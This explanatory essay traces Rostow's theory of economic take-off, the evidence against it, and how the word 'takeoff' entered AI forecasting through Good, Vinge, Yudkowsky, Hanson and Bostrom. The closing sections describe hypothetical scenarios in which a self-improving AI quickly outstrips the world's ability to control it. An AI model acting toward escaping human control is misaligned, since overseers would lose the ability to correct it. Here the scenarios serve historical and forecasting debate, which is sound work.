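# Rostow's "take-off into self-sustained growth" and the word "takeoff" in AI forecasting

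## What Rostow meant by take-off

The economic historian W. W. Rostow used "take-off" for a stage of two or three decades in which a national economy changes so that growth becomes normal. In writing about artificial intelligence, "takeoff" means the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, or the economic acceleration that AI brings.

Walt Whitman Rostow (1916–2003) was an American economic historian who specialized in nineteenth-century Britain. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1950 to 1961 and then held government posts until 1969, finally as the president's national security adviser. He was using the term "take-off" by 1952. According to *Historical growth modelling*, a survey chapter on theories of growth, he then meant "an increase in the volume and productivity of investment" that brings a lasting rise in income per head. A longer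 treatment, *The take-off into self-sustained growth*, came out as an MIT paper in 1955, and the *Economic Journal* printed an article under that title in March 1956. The best-known version is in his book *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), which sold more than 250,000 copies in its first dozen years. Rostow subtitled it *A Non-Communist Manifesto* because he offered it as an alternative to Karl Marx's theory of history.

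The book sorts all societies into five stages. In the traditional society, people do not regularly apply modern science to production, and output per head has a ceiling. In the preconditions for take-off, a society builds railways, roads and banks, begins to modernize its farming and acquires an effective central state, often because a more advanced power has intruded on it. In the take-off, modern industry expands from an enclave to dominate the economy. In the drive to maturity, modern technology spreads from a few industries to most of the economy's resources. In the age of high mass-consumption, the leading industries shift toward cars, household appliances and services, and further technical advance is no longer the society's overriding aim.

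Rostow thought that traditional societies did change. Farmers opened new land, trade rose and fell, and some inventions raised output a good deal. But as Rostow (1959) put it in an article also called *The Stages of Economic Growth*, these societies lacked an understanding of the physical world that could make invention a regular flow instead of a stock of lucky finds. So a burst of growth is a take-off only if the growth continues.

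### The three conditions

A take-off must meet all three parts of Rostow's strict definition. Deaver's 1970 doctoral dissertation, *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development*, quotes them from Rostow's book.

Rostow's first condition for take-off is a rise in productive investment from 5% or less of national income to over 10%. He counted net investment, which excludes spending that replaces worn-out capital. The second condition is rapid growth in one or more substantial manufacturing sectors. The third is a political, social and institutional framework that exploits the expansion and "gives to growth an on-going character". A country may already have this framework or acquire it quickly.

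The investment figure became the most famous part of Rostow's account, and economic historians soon disputed whether the jump had happened. Rostow stated the figure loosely, writing in his summary chapter that the rate "may rise from, say," 5% to 10% or more. He also allowed exceptions at the lower end. Canada before the 1890s and Argentina before 1914 could invest more than 5% while still in the preconditions stage, because they needed a great deal of transport and other basic capital, much of it funded by foreigners, before modern industry could get going.

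The third condition is the hardest to measure. To quantify it, Deaver used government consumption as a share of total output, which is a poor proxy for a "framework". But Rostow gave politics a great deal of weight. He thought the immediate stimulus to take-off was mainly technological in Britain, the United States and Canada, but that elsewhere take-off had to wait until a group that treated economic modernization as serious political business won power. That group could accommodate its opponents rather than destroy them. Rostow's examples are Germany, where the Junkers, the landed nobility, kept an important role in industrialization, and Japan, where much of the traditional society persisted after 1880.

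### From a new industry to steady growth

In Rostow's account, a take-off usually begins with a sharp stimulus. This could be a political revolution, a new technique, a jump in export prices, or a large inflow of foreign capital, such as the United States received from the late 1840s. None of these would have a lasting effect without the sequence of developments that follows.

A new industry, using new methods, expands fast and earns high profits. Its owners reinvest a large part of them in new plants. The plants need workers, and the workers need housing and services, so towns grow. The plants also need machinery and materials, which gives other manufacturers a reason to expand and modernize. Much of the extra income goes to people who save a large share of it and invest their savings in modern businesses, so investment rises faster than income. More people become entrepreneurs, and they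 direct the growing flow of funds into further ventures. Farming has to change at the same time. Rostow called a revolution in farm productivity an essential condition of a successful take-off, because a modernizing society needs far more agricultural produce.

A leading sector is an industry that starts this sequence by growing fast, using new methods and pulling other industries along. In Britain and New England it was cotton textiles. In the United States as a whole, France, Germany, Canada and Russia it was the railways, and in Sweden it was modern timber-cutting together with railways. Rostow did not insist on any particular industry, and he also listed food processing, oil, shipbuilding, the manufacture of previously imported goods, and even rapid military expansion among the things that had helped to supply the first surge.

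Rostow took it as an "extremely significant empirical hypothesis" that every industry slows down after an early phase of rapid growth, for reasons of both supply and demand. An economy that relied on its first leading sector would therefore slow down with it, so for growth to continue, new sectors have to speed up as old ones slow. Where take-off had centred on railways, coal, iron and heavy engineering, the next leading sectors were steel, new kinds of ships, chemicals, electricity and machine tools. Sweden moved from timber to wood pulp and paper, and from ore to high-grade steel. In *The Political Economy of the Marshallian Long Period* (1984), an essay on his own career, Rostow described sustained growth as "a race" to bring in such sectors in time.

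Rostow called growth "self-sustained" if the economy could recover from a shock by moving investment into other sectors. Growth could still falter after take-off, and he described the next stage as one of "sustained if fluctuating progress". Earlier industrial surges had ended because the societies around them lacked the entrepreneurs, technicians and sources of capital to recover in this way. He made the take-off about two decades long because a five-year boom would not show whether a country had that resilience.

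"Self-sustained" growth is steady rather than ever faster. Rostow repeatedly compared it to compound interest. After take-off, output grows by roughly the same percentage each year, so the yearly additions get larger as the base does. The growth rate rises during the take-off, but Rostow described no mechanism that would make it go on rising without limit. If anything, he expected people to lose interest in raising their incomes. Once they had cars and appliances, they might prefer larger families or more leisure, and he wondered in print about "babies, boredom, three-day week-ends". In 1980 he published a book called *Why the Poor Get Richer and the Rich Slow Down*.

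Economists who explained the idea compared it to an airplane's flight. Deaver quotes Simon Kuznets, an economist who became one of Rostow's main critics, on what he took the word to suggest. Checking and fueling are the preconditions, then a brief acceleration lifts the airplane off the ground, and self-sustained flight follows. The comparison suits the theory well enough, since an airplane accelerates hard on the runway but not for the rest of the journey.

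### The investment arithmetic

Why 5% and 10%? The figures come from a simple growth formula that most development economists of the 1950s had in their heads, the Harrod-Domar model, named after the economists Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar:

growth of output = investment rate ÷ capital-output ratio

The capital-output ratio is the number of units of new capital needed to raise yearly output by one unit. Suppose the ratio is 3.5 and a country with a national income of 100 invests 5. Its output then rises by 5 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.4, which is growth of about 1.4% a year. If the population grows at the same rate, income per head stays the same even though total output is growing.

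If the society instead invests 10% of its income, output grows by 10 ÷ 3.5, or about 2.9% a year. After subtracting population growth of 1.4%, income per head rises by about 1.4% a year and doubles in roughly fifty years. That is a large change for a society whose income per head had not been growing, but it is far from explosive growth.

Rostow gave a similar illustration in his 1956 article. He also assumed a ratio of 3.5, with population growing by 1 to 1.5% a year. Keeping income per head level then requires investing 3.5 to 5.25% of national income, and raising it by 2% a year requires 10.5 to 12.5%. (The formula gives 12.25% at the upper end, so he rounded up.) The two calculations agree, and investing exactly 10% would raise income per head by slightly less than 2% a year.

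The result depends heavily on the ratio of capital to output. If a country uses its capital badly and needs 5 units for each extra unit of output, investing 10% yields growth of only 2%, and income per head rises by 0.6% a year. A bigger problem for Rostow is that the formula has no threshold at 10%. With a ratio of 3.5, investing 7% gives output growth of 2%, and a country that moved from 5% to 10% over a century would see its growth rise just as gradually. The formula shows that a country has to invest more for income per head to rise, but it doesn't explain why the change should be sudden.

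Rostow partly conceded this. In the 1959 article he called the 10% investment rate "a result" of take-off and one key sign of it, and he described defining take-off by that rate as "essentially tautological". If the capital-output ratio and population growth are fixed, a steady rise in income per head is equivalent to investment above a certain level. To explain why take-off was sudden, he needed the leading sectors, which grew rapidly early on and stimulated growth in the sectors around them.

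Albert Fishlow, an economist at Berkeley, thought that Rostow had never connected these two accounts. In a 1965 review that Deaver summarizes, Fishlow distinguished a theory about sectors, in which demand passes from one industry to the next and resources are assumed to be available, from a theory about totals, in which saving is the constraint. Rostow moved between them without explaining when each applied. Fishlow found the sectoral account much more useful.

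In the essay on his career, Rostow answered that there had only ever been one theory. Rapid growth in the leading sectors raises incomes and investment, and higher incomes increase demand for what those sectors make. The rise in investment was "at least as much the result" of earlier growth in particular industries as a cause of it. He blamed the confusion partly on himself, for not stressing the point enough, and partly on economists who were used to treating the investment rate as something that changes independently. His reply about causes is reasonable, but it also makes the best-known number in the theory a result of take-off, and a 10% investment rate would not by itself show that a take-off had produced it.

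### Dates, and a date for the end of aid

Rostow dated his stages for individual countries and put Britain's take-off at 1783–1802. The other take-off dates below are rough ones from his summary chapter. The leading sectors and the years of technological maturity are those he gave in 1959.

| Country | Take-off | Leading sector | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | Cotton textiles | 1850 |
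| United States | Several decades before 1860 | Railways; cotton in New England | 1900 |
| France | Several decades before 1860 | Railways | 1910 |
| Germany | Third quarter of the 19th century | Railways | 1910 |
| Japan | Fourth quarter of the 19th century | Not specified | 1940 |
| Russia | About 25 years before 1914 | Railways | 1950 |
| Canada | About 25 years before 1914 | Railways | 1950 |
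| India | Began in the 1950s | Not specified | – |
| China | Began in the 1950s | Not specified | – |

Rostow noticed that maturity came about sixty years after the start of take-off, although he had dated the two stages by different criteria. In 1959 he called this "an oddity" and admitted that he had no argument to explain it, but he guessed that the cause might be six decades of compound interest on the capital stock and three generations of living with growth. He repeated the guess in the 1960 book and warned against dogmatism about the exact length of the interval.

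Unlike the other entries, those for India and China were forecasts. Rostow was writing within a decade of the supposed start of their take-offs, and by his own standard it takes about two decades to tell a take-off from a surge that fails.

Rostow's idea of take-off was a forecast with a use in policy. While he developed the theory, he worked at MIT's Center for International Studies and wrote *The Objectives of Economic Aid* (1956) and *The Strategy of Foreign Aid, 1961* (1960). In 1957 he and his colleague Max Millikan published *A Proposal: Key to an Effective Foreign Policy*, which called for a large, long-term American program of aid to poor countries. Taxpayers could fairly ask when such a program would end, and the idea of take-off supplied an answer. Aid to India, for example, had to continue only until India could raise enough capital by itself to keep growing, whatever its income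 was by then.

For example, suppose the country with an income of 100 saves 5, and foreign aid supplies the rest of what it needs to invest 10% of its income each year. Output then grows by about 2.9% a year. Suppose also that people save a fifth of any additional income, well above the twentieth they saved before. When income reaches 150, the country saves 15, which is the full 10%, and the aid can stop. Income takes a little over fourteen years to reach that level, which is within Rostow's two decades. But if people save only a tenth of the additional income, or less, domestic saving never reaches 10% of income, and the country continues to need aid to invest at that rate.

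## Whether national economies took off as Rostow said

In 1960 the International Economic Association held a conference on Rostow's theory in Konstanz, West Germany. Specialists presented evidence on Britain, the United States, Germany, France, Japan and Russia, and Rostow (1963) edited the papers as *The Economics of Take-off into Sustained Growth*. Most of the standard objections date from that conference or from reviews of his book over the next few years.

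### Kuznets's tests for a stage

Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, first set out what any theory of stages needs, which Deaver lists as five requirements. A stage must have testable features common to all the countries concerned, or to an important group of them. Those features must be unique to the stage, at least in combination. The theory must explain how the stage arises from the one before, which takes more than calling the earlier stage a preparation. It must also explain how the stage leads to the next one and specify which countries the theory covers.

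Take-off had testable features, above all the jump in investment, but Kuznets doubted that they were distinctive, because much of what Rostow assigned to take-off had already happened in the preconditions stage. H. J. Habakkuk, a British economic historian, found that changes Rostow assigned to the preconditions also happened later. In England the main changes in transport and farming came during the acceleration of growth, and in Russia the relevant changes in farming came after the supposed take-off was under way. If the preconditions arrive together with the take-off, a theory has to explain them too and cannot use them to explain the take-off.

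Kuznets (1963), in *Notes on the Take-Off*, also regretted that Rostow had not spelled out what separates modern growth from earlier kinds. His own list of distinguishing features included a sustained rise in output per head, usually alongside fast population growth, and a shift of workers into industry and cities. He attributed these changes to a growing stock of useful knowledge from modern science and to institutions able to exploit it. Rostow would have agreed with nearly all of that, but the two disagreed over whether modern growth began in one short, identifiable burst.

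### The investment figures

In a 1961 monograph, Kuznets gathered long-run estimates of investment from specialists in many countries. The estimates covered seven of the thirteen countries for which Rostow had given take-off dates. The table shows those dates beside the figures Deaver reports.

| Country | Rostow's take-off | Investment as a share of national product |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | England and Wales: 4% in 1700–40, 5.5% in 1740–70, 6.5% in 1770–1800. United Kingdom: 10% only in the 1860s |
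| Germany | 1850–73 | 8.4% in 1851–60, 11.6% in 1871–80 |
| Sweden | 1868–90 | About 5.5% in the 1860s, 10% only in the 1930s |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 6.7% in 1887–96, still below 10% in 1914 |
| Canada | 1896–1914 | Rose much as Rostow described |
| Argentina | From 1935 | Well above 10% for most of 1900–30, then below 10% until after the Second World War |
| United States | 1843–60 | No figures before 1869 |

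Britain matters most because it was Rostow's model case and its figures begin some eighty years before its take-off. Its investment rate rose from about 5% to 10%, but this took about a century. Sweden took some seventy years, although its figures are rough because Kuznets had only gross investment and assumed that 60% of it was net. Germany passed 10% in the period Rostow named, but it started from 8.4%, so the full doubling probably took longer than he allowed. Argentina had already passed 10% a generation before its take-off, which is awkward for Rostow even though he made an exception for countries that invested more than 5% beforehand.

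Kuznets concluded that the figures did not confirm a doubling of investment or the sharp acceleration of output that it implied. He added that the evidence was "not conclusive", since for most countries nobody knew how low investment had been beforehand. Everett Hagen, a colleague of Rostow's at MIT, suspected in *Economic Structure and Economic Growth* (1959) that income per head had begun to rise gradually everywhere, and that growth seemed to take off suddenly only because earlier statistics were lacking.

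The economist P. T. Bauer and the historian Charles Wilson called the 10% threshold arbitrary. Rostow's own arithmetic supports them. With a capital-output ratio of 3.5 and a stationary population, a country that invests 5% of its income raises income per head by 1.4% a year. That is as fast as a country that invests 10% while its population grows by 1.4% a year. Rapid technical progress would lower the required investment rate further.

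Rostow defended himself by arguing that higher investment is as much a result of growth as its cause. If so, his account of leading sectors could still hold, since investment could lag behind a burst of growth in cotton or railways. But the first of his three conditions still fails, because it requires the investment rate to double during the take-off.

Rostow also believed that Kuznets had come round to his view. In *Coda*, Rostow (1990) wrote that in a narrow sense the debate had ended in 1971, when Kuznets published *Economic Growth of Nations*. By Rostow's account, Kuznets there modified his position on several points, including investment, concluded that the passage to modern growth did involve a discontinuity, and dated its beginning in eight countries. Rostow found the dates "quite consistent" with his own. This agreement supports the view that modern growth has a datable beginning,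 but it does not establish whether the acceleration took twenty years or a hundred.

### Late starters and the great spurt

Kuznets had also complained that Rostow neglected how far behind a country was when it began to industrialize. Alexander Gerschenkron, a Harvard economic historian who spoke at Konstanz on Russia, had made this the centre of a rival theory in his 1951 essay "Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective".

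Gerschenkron argued that a country that industrializes late does so in a "great spurt" of rapid industrial growth, which is faster the more backward the country is. A late starter can import machines that took others decades to develop, so it has more to gain from moving quickly. It also tends to build larger plants, favour heavy industry over consumer goods and hold down living standards while it invests.

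A backward country lacks much of what had helped Britain industrialize, such as private wealth available to invest, experienced entrepreneurs and prosperous farmers who buy manufactured goods. Gerschenkron argued that it finds substitutes. In Germany, large banks gave industry long-term capital and often guidance. Russia was too poor for banks to do this at first, so the state raised the money through taxes and created demand for industry by building railways. A prerequisite for industrialization in Britain could therefore be one of its effects in Russia.

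Like Rostow, Gerschenkron expected industrial growth to jump rather than rise gradually. But he rejected the idea that every country passes through the same sequence and must first acquire the same preconditions. He also thought a spurt could fail, as he argued had happened in Austria in a later book, *An Economic Spurt That Failed*.

Rostow's theory was less uniform than this contrast suggests. He thought the push to modernize outside the pioneering countries came largely from "reactive nationalism", the wish of a humiliated people to stand up to more advanced powers. In the essay on his own career, he ranked this motive at least as high as profit. He also wrote that each developing country was in a significant sense unique, and that aid had to suit their different capacities. But these differences affected why and when a country took off much more than what happened once it did. Albert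 Fishlow objected that Rostow applied one simple model to both nineteenth-century and twentieth-century take-offs.

The investment figures support Gerschenkron on Britain, which started earliest and very gradually. They support him less on Sweden and Japan, where investment also rose slowly. But his claim was about industrial output, which can surge without an equally sharp rise in the share of income invested.

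### Railways, rules and parameters

Fishlow preferred Rostow's account of sectors to his account of national totals, though he disputed the main American example of a leading sector, the railways. Rostow held that railways had made other industries grow by buying iron, coal and machinery. But when American pig-iron output first grew rapidly, in the 1840s, rails were an insignificant part of demand. Locomotives burned wood, so the railways needed little coal. Nearly all the locomotive builders had started as machinery firms serving textile mills and steamboats, so the railways had not created the machinery industry.

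Fishlow thought the railways mattered mainly because they opened up farmland in the 1850s, and that their repair shops also trained mechanics across the country. This evidence suggests that an industry can transform an economy by making something cheaper for its users, without the chain of purchases from suppliers that Rostow stressed. Fishlow still credited Rostow with putting productivity at the centre of his theory, when most models of the time dealt only with the accumulation of capital.

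According to Rostow's essay, Robert Solow, an MIT economist who developed a leading model of growth, asked him at Konstanz for a more exact account, with the "rules of behavior, parameters, and initial conditions" of take-off. This meant stating how an economy's savers and firms respond to events, how strong those responses are, and what the economy looks like at the start. Anyone could then calculate the path of output and see whether it accelerated suddenly.

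Rostow replied that the problem might have no solution, because growth also depends on social and political change. He then offered a partial answer. The initial condition was a minimum stock of transport and other basic capital. The change in rules was that businesses began to use available new techniques, first in the leading sectors and then in the industries connected to them. The speed of growth would depend partly on how quickly entrepreneurs closed the gap between the techniques in use and the best ones available.

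A researcher can use this to decide where to look, but Rostow gave no figure for the minimum stock of capital and no way to establish in advance that behaviour had changed, so nobody could derive a two-decade take-off from it. Rostow rejected Solow's standard, writing that no great work in economics since *The Wealth of Nations* would exist if its author had accepted that standard.

### Recognizing a take-off

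Habakkuk argued that, because of this vagueness, observers can identify a take-off only after growth has lasted a long time. Rostow dated Turkey's take-off to 1937, but in a footnote written almost a quarter of a century after that date, he said it remained to be seen whether Turkey had made the transition to self-sustained growth. Habakkuk suspected that "self-sustaining" growth was just ordinary growth under a name that seemed to guarantee it would continue.

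Rostow had chosen two decades because a shorter boom would prove little, but the Turkish footnote suggests that even two decades were not enough. Take-offs, like recessions, are easier to date once they are over. That may be enough for a historian, but an aid donor who wants to know when payments can stop needs a sign that is visible at the time. A. K. Cairncross, an economist at Glasgow, asked whether a country could take off twice, or keep "fluttering" without ever leaving the ground. Fishlow noted that an orderly sequence of stages left out some of the most interesting cases, including Latin American economies that had stalled well into the transition.

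### When English growth began

Researchers have since filled in much of the early record that Kuznets lacked, at least for Britain. In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth during the Industrial Revolution. Because output at the end of the period was better known, slower growth implied higher output at the start. Britain must therefore have been richer by the mid-eighteenth century than historians had thought, and already growing for some time.

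Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, traced English productivity back to 1250. Productivity here means the part of output that the quantities of land, labour and capital do not account for. Since nobody recorded national output in the Middle Ages, they inferred it from wages and population. In their simplest version,

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z ÷ L)^α

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is labour and α measures how much output depends on land. When population grows, more people work the same land and wages fall. If wages fall by less than the formula predicts, productivity must have risen.

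The Black Death of 1348 made it possible to measure α, because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Over the next three centuries, population and wages moved in opposite directions, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. After that, they began to rise together. Using a fuller model that includes capital, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and about 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

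The estimated size of the later acceleration depends on the treatment of land. If population doubled while wages stayed the same, productivity must have risen by 41% if α is 0.5, but by only 23% if α is 0.3. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that α fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860, as coal and steam engines replaced sources of energy that took up land. When they held α constant, estimated productivity growth after 1800 was 16% a decade. They therefore attributed much of the faster growth in output to this change in the structure of the economy.

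The result is mixed for Rostow. Productivity was already rising a century before the early 1700s, when he said western Europe's preconditions stage began. By 1800 it had risen by nearly half, which is close to what Hagen had guessed and hard to reconcile with a short passage from stagnation to growth. But growth did speed up soon after the dates Rostow gave for Britain's take-off, and the structure of the economy changed at the same time.

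Measures of knowledge show a similar pattern. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) used publications to track theoretical and practical knowledge in Britain. Both grew slowly after 1700 and markedly faster by the middle of the century, and practical knowledge increased more sharply. This fits Rostow and Kuznets's shared idea that invention became a regular flow, but it puts the acceleration some decades before 1783.

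### A test across countries

The economist William Easterly looked for take-offs in the rest of the world in *Reliving the 50s* (2006), a response to the revived argument that a large increase in aid could launch poor countries into lasting growth. He counted a take-off where income per head grew by between −0.5% and 0.5% a year in one period and by more than 1.5% a year in every later period.

Among today's rich countries, only Japan passed. Its growth rose from 0.2% a year in 1820–70 to 1.5% in 1870–1913 and was higher afterward. The median rich country's growth rose more gradually, from 0.2% before 1820 to 0.8%, 1.3%, 1.6% and then 2.8% after 1960. Of 44 developing countries with long records, five passed: Hong Kong, India, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. A second version of the test allowed faster or slower growth beforehand but required more than 2% afterward. China, Indonesia,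 Taiwan and Vietnam also passed this version, but Hong Kong, India and Singapore did not.

The test can miss Rostow's nineteenth-century take-offs. British growth rose from 0.3% a year in 1700–1820 to 1.3% in 1820–70, a large change that still fell short of the threshold. The test also averages growth over long periods, which can make a sudden jump look gradual. If a country's growth had jumped from 0.2% to 1.6% in 1850, its average for 1820–70 would have been about 0.8%. Easterly also used a statistical method that finds breaks in yearly figures. Costa Rica was the only country that passed under every definition of zero and positive growth he used. But his yearly figures began in 1870 at the earliest, too late to cover the take-offs of Britain, France and the United States.

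Easterly's evidence counts more heavily against the claim that growth, once established, becomes normal. Countries most often failed the first test because their growth later fell back below 1.5%. Latin America grew by 2.5% a year in 1950–75 and by 0.8% a year in the next quarter-century. Easterly also cites work by Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik on episodes in which growth rose by at least two percentage points for at least eight years. These were most frequent in the poorest quarter of countries, and most did not last. Rostow had always distinguished a burst of growth from a take-off, but if most bursts fade, the start of one is weak evidence that a take-off has begun.

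Easterly also found that investment in 1950–75 did not significantly predict which countries took off. Singapore invested 43% of its output and Hong Kong 31%, but South Korea was close to the world median and Taiwan slightly below it. He had no investment figures from before 1950, so he could not check whether the investment rate had doubled.

His growth figures do allow a check on four take-offs that Rostow dated to his own lifetime. Argentina, which Rostow said took off from 1935, had no growth per head between 1975 and 2001. Turkey grew by 3.5% a year in 1950–75 and 1.7% afterward, and missed the first test only because it had already been growing by 0.8% before 1950. Growth sped up in India and China, as Rostow had forecast. India's growth per head rose from −0.2% a year in 1913–50 to 1.5% in 1950–75 and 3.0% afterward, and China's rose from −0.6% to 2.8% and then 5.4%. But neither country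 grew in the way Rostow's aid proposals assumed. Both invested a smaller share of output in 1950–75 than most of the world, India received less aid relative to its income than the typical developing country, and China received practically none.

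## How the word entered AI forecasting, and whether it came from Rostow

The idea of an AI takeoff is older than the term. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as Alan Turing's research assistant, set it out in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

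Good finished his first draft in April 1963, according to his note on the paper, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. Economists were still arguing about Rostow's "take-off" that year, but Good called progress that feeds on itself an "explosion", which is a different metaphor.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, took up Good's argument thirty years later at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He quoted the passage on the intelligence explosion and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought progress might then overturn all the old rules "in the blink of an eye". Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, called the event the Singularity and the process behind it a "runaway". The essay never uses "takeoff", but it does use one image from aerodynamics, comparing the approaching Singularity to the shock wave that forms as something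 accelerates through a critical speed.

### September 1998

The word appears five years later, in an argument about Vinge's essay. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, wanted a more critical discussion of the Singularity than he had seen. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The debate then moved to the Extropians mailing list for two weeks in September 1998. The list's members were enthusiastic about radical technological change.

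One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He was planning a "seed AI", a program that improves its own design. In a message of 8 September, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that such a program would advance in sharp jumps separated by bottlenecks. He thought each gain in intelligence would either make the program efficient enough to "sustain the reaction" or fail to do so, with little room for slow, steady progress in between.

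Hanson had raised three objections, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply. First, smarter creatures are better at making improvements, but they have already used up the easy ones. Second, growth is social, since the whole world economy improves together rather than one creature improving itself alone. Third, most growth comes from many small improvements, because large easy ones are rare. Yudkowsky answered that a program rewriting itself had no precedent in nature, so comparisons with other kinds of growth could not settle much. The precedent he did use was the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons.

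On 12 September Yudkowsky used "takeoff", the word that later caught on. This is its earliest known use in the debate, and it describes the slow case. Another member had pointed out that the Singularity in one of Vinge's novels came from linking human minds, without any AI. Yudkowsky replied that enhancing human intelligence would have "a relatively long takeoff time", because it needs a cycle of two steps, in which technology makes people smarter and smarter people then make better technology. An AI that improves itself needs only one step. The surgical methods he had in mind for humans would also take years and have to begin in infancy.

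Four days later Hanson forwarded a message from Vinge to the list. It contains the earliest known uses of "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" among the posts that Hanson preserved from the Extropians email list (1998). Vinge described three possible futures: no Singularity, a hard takeoff or a soft takeoff. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff if the Singularity came through AI. A "gentle" takeoff seemed more likely to him if people and their machines slowly merged into something like a single organism. He rated a "very hard takeoff" from large networks of small devices as the most probable scenario.

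Vinge defined neither term, so he presumably expected his readers to understand them. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) credits Yudkowsky with coining "hard takeoff", but the surviving messages suggest that Vinge is more likely to have coined it. Either of them could have picked up the word from earlier, unrecorded conversations.

On 17 September, meanwhile, Hanson (1998) wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person willing to defend "explosive growth", which Hanson defined as "sudden very rapid world economic growth". He asked which other processes Yudkowsky would accept as comparisons, and listed several, including the evolution of life, the growth of cities, the domestication of animals and recent world economic growth. He did not list the industrialization of particular countries, the subject of Rostow's theory.

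The next day Hanson criticized the best argument for explosive growth that he had found, a calculation from one of Yudkowsky's web pages. Suppose that computers as capable as people take two years to double the speed of computers. Running twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which computing power would be infinite. Hanson replied that doubling the number of people who work on computer hardware would probably not halve the time that hardware takes to double in speed, so there was little reason to expect such a simple relationship for machines. Yudkowsky said that he had meant the calculation only as an illustration of positive feedback. His actual forecast was no more cautious: once a transhuman AI was running on hardware equal to a human brain, the Singularity would follow in between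 one hour and one year.

### Definitions and durations

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2001) defined "hard takeoff" in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for building AI that would benefit people. He described it as a Singularity scenario in which a mind goes from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to "strong transhumanity or superintelligence" in days or hours. By "strong transhumanity" he meant a gap like the one between a human and a chimpanzee. The glossary has no entry for "soft takeoff".

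By April 2002, a member of the list could mention "soft takeoff, hard takeoff, etc." without explaining either phrase. The message, which Yudkowsky (2002) answered, recalled people discussing them at a conference called Extro 5. Vinge defined both phrases in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might disagree about when it had begun and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, more like an avalanche or an earthquake than a social change. Vinge found it hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. He hoped work on enhancing human intelligence would help researchers keep up with events.

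The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced the pair with three speeds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), based on the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives his ranges. The last row of the table comes from *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the subject.

| Work | Term | Duration |
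|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1998 | Hard and soft takeoff | Not stated |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Hard takeoff | Hours or days |
| Vinge, 2005 | Hard takeoff | Perhaps under 100 hours |
| Vinge, 2005 | Soft takeoff | Years |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Fast takeoff | Minutes to days |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Moderate takeoff | Months to years |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Slow takeoff | Decades to centuries |
| LessWrong | Soft takeoff | Years or decades |

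Bostrom's fast takeoff is close to the older hard takeoff, but his slow takeoff is much slower than Vinge's soft one. Vinge would call a three-year transition soft, while Bostrom would call it moderate. A two-week transition falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate ranges.

All these definitions concern what AI systems can do, and none requires any change in the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a rapid takeoff could happen inside a laboratory before the laboratory's products had much economic effect.

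### The FOOM debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their name for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. They disagreed about how abrupt the change would be, and even more about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

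His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson called this a perfect storm for "a tool-takeoff scenario". But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

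Hanson also listed conditions that help the best competitor pull far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and others that hold it back, such as information leaks. One early form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals. The pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he argued that large systems improve more smoothly than their parts, so the world economy should improve most smoothly of all.

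Yudkowsky accepted the list but thought it needed "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further improvement. He believed this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term. Engelbart's example is good evidence that clever tools for making tools are not enough, but it is weaker evidence about AI because his tools still needed people to do the thinking. Yudkowsky's argument was about a system that does its own thinking.

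Yudkowsky and Hanson also used "takeoff" differently. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson should have called one of his posts "Local vs. Global Takeoff", so for him a takeoff could involve one project or the whole world, though he expected a local one. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* contrasts Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a single intelligence quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it, with Hanson's, in which a whole population of AIs comes into existence. Hanson used "tool-takeoff" for a scenario he doubted, in which one team's tools let it overtake everyone else. He used other terms, including "growth mode", for changes in the growth of the whole economy.

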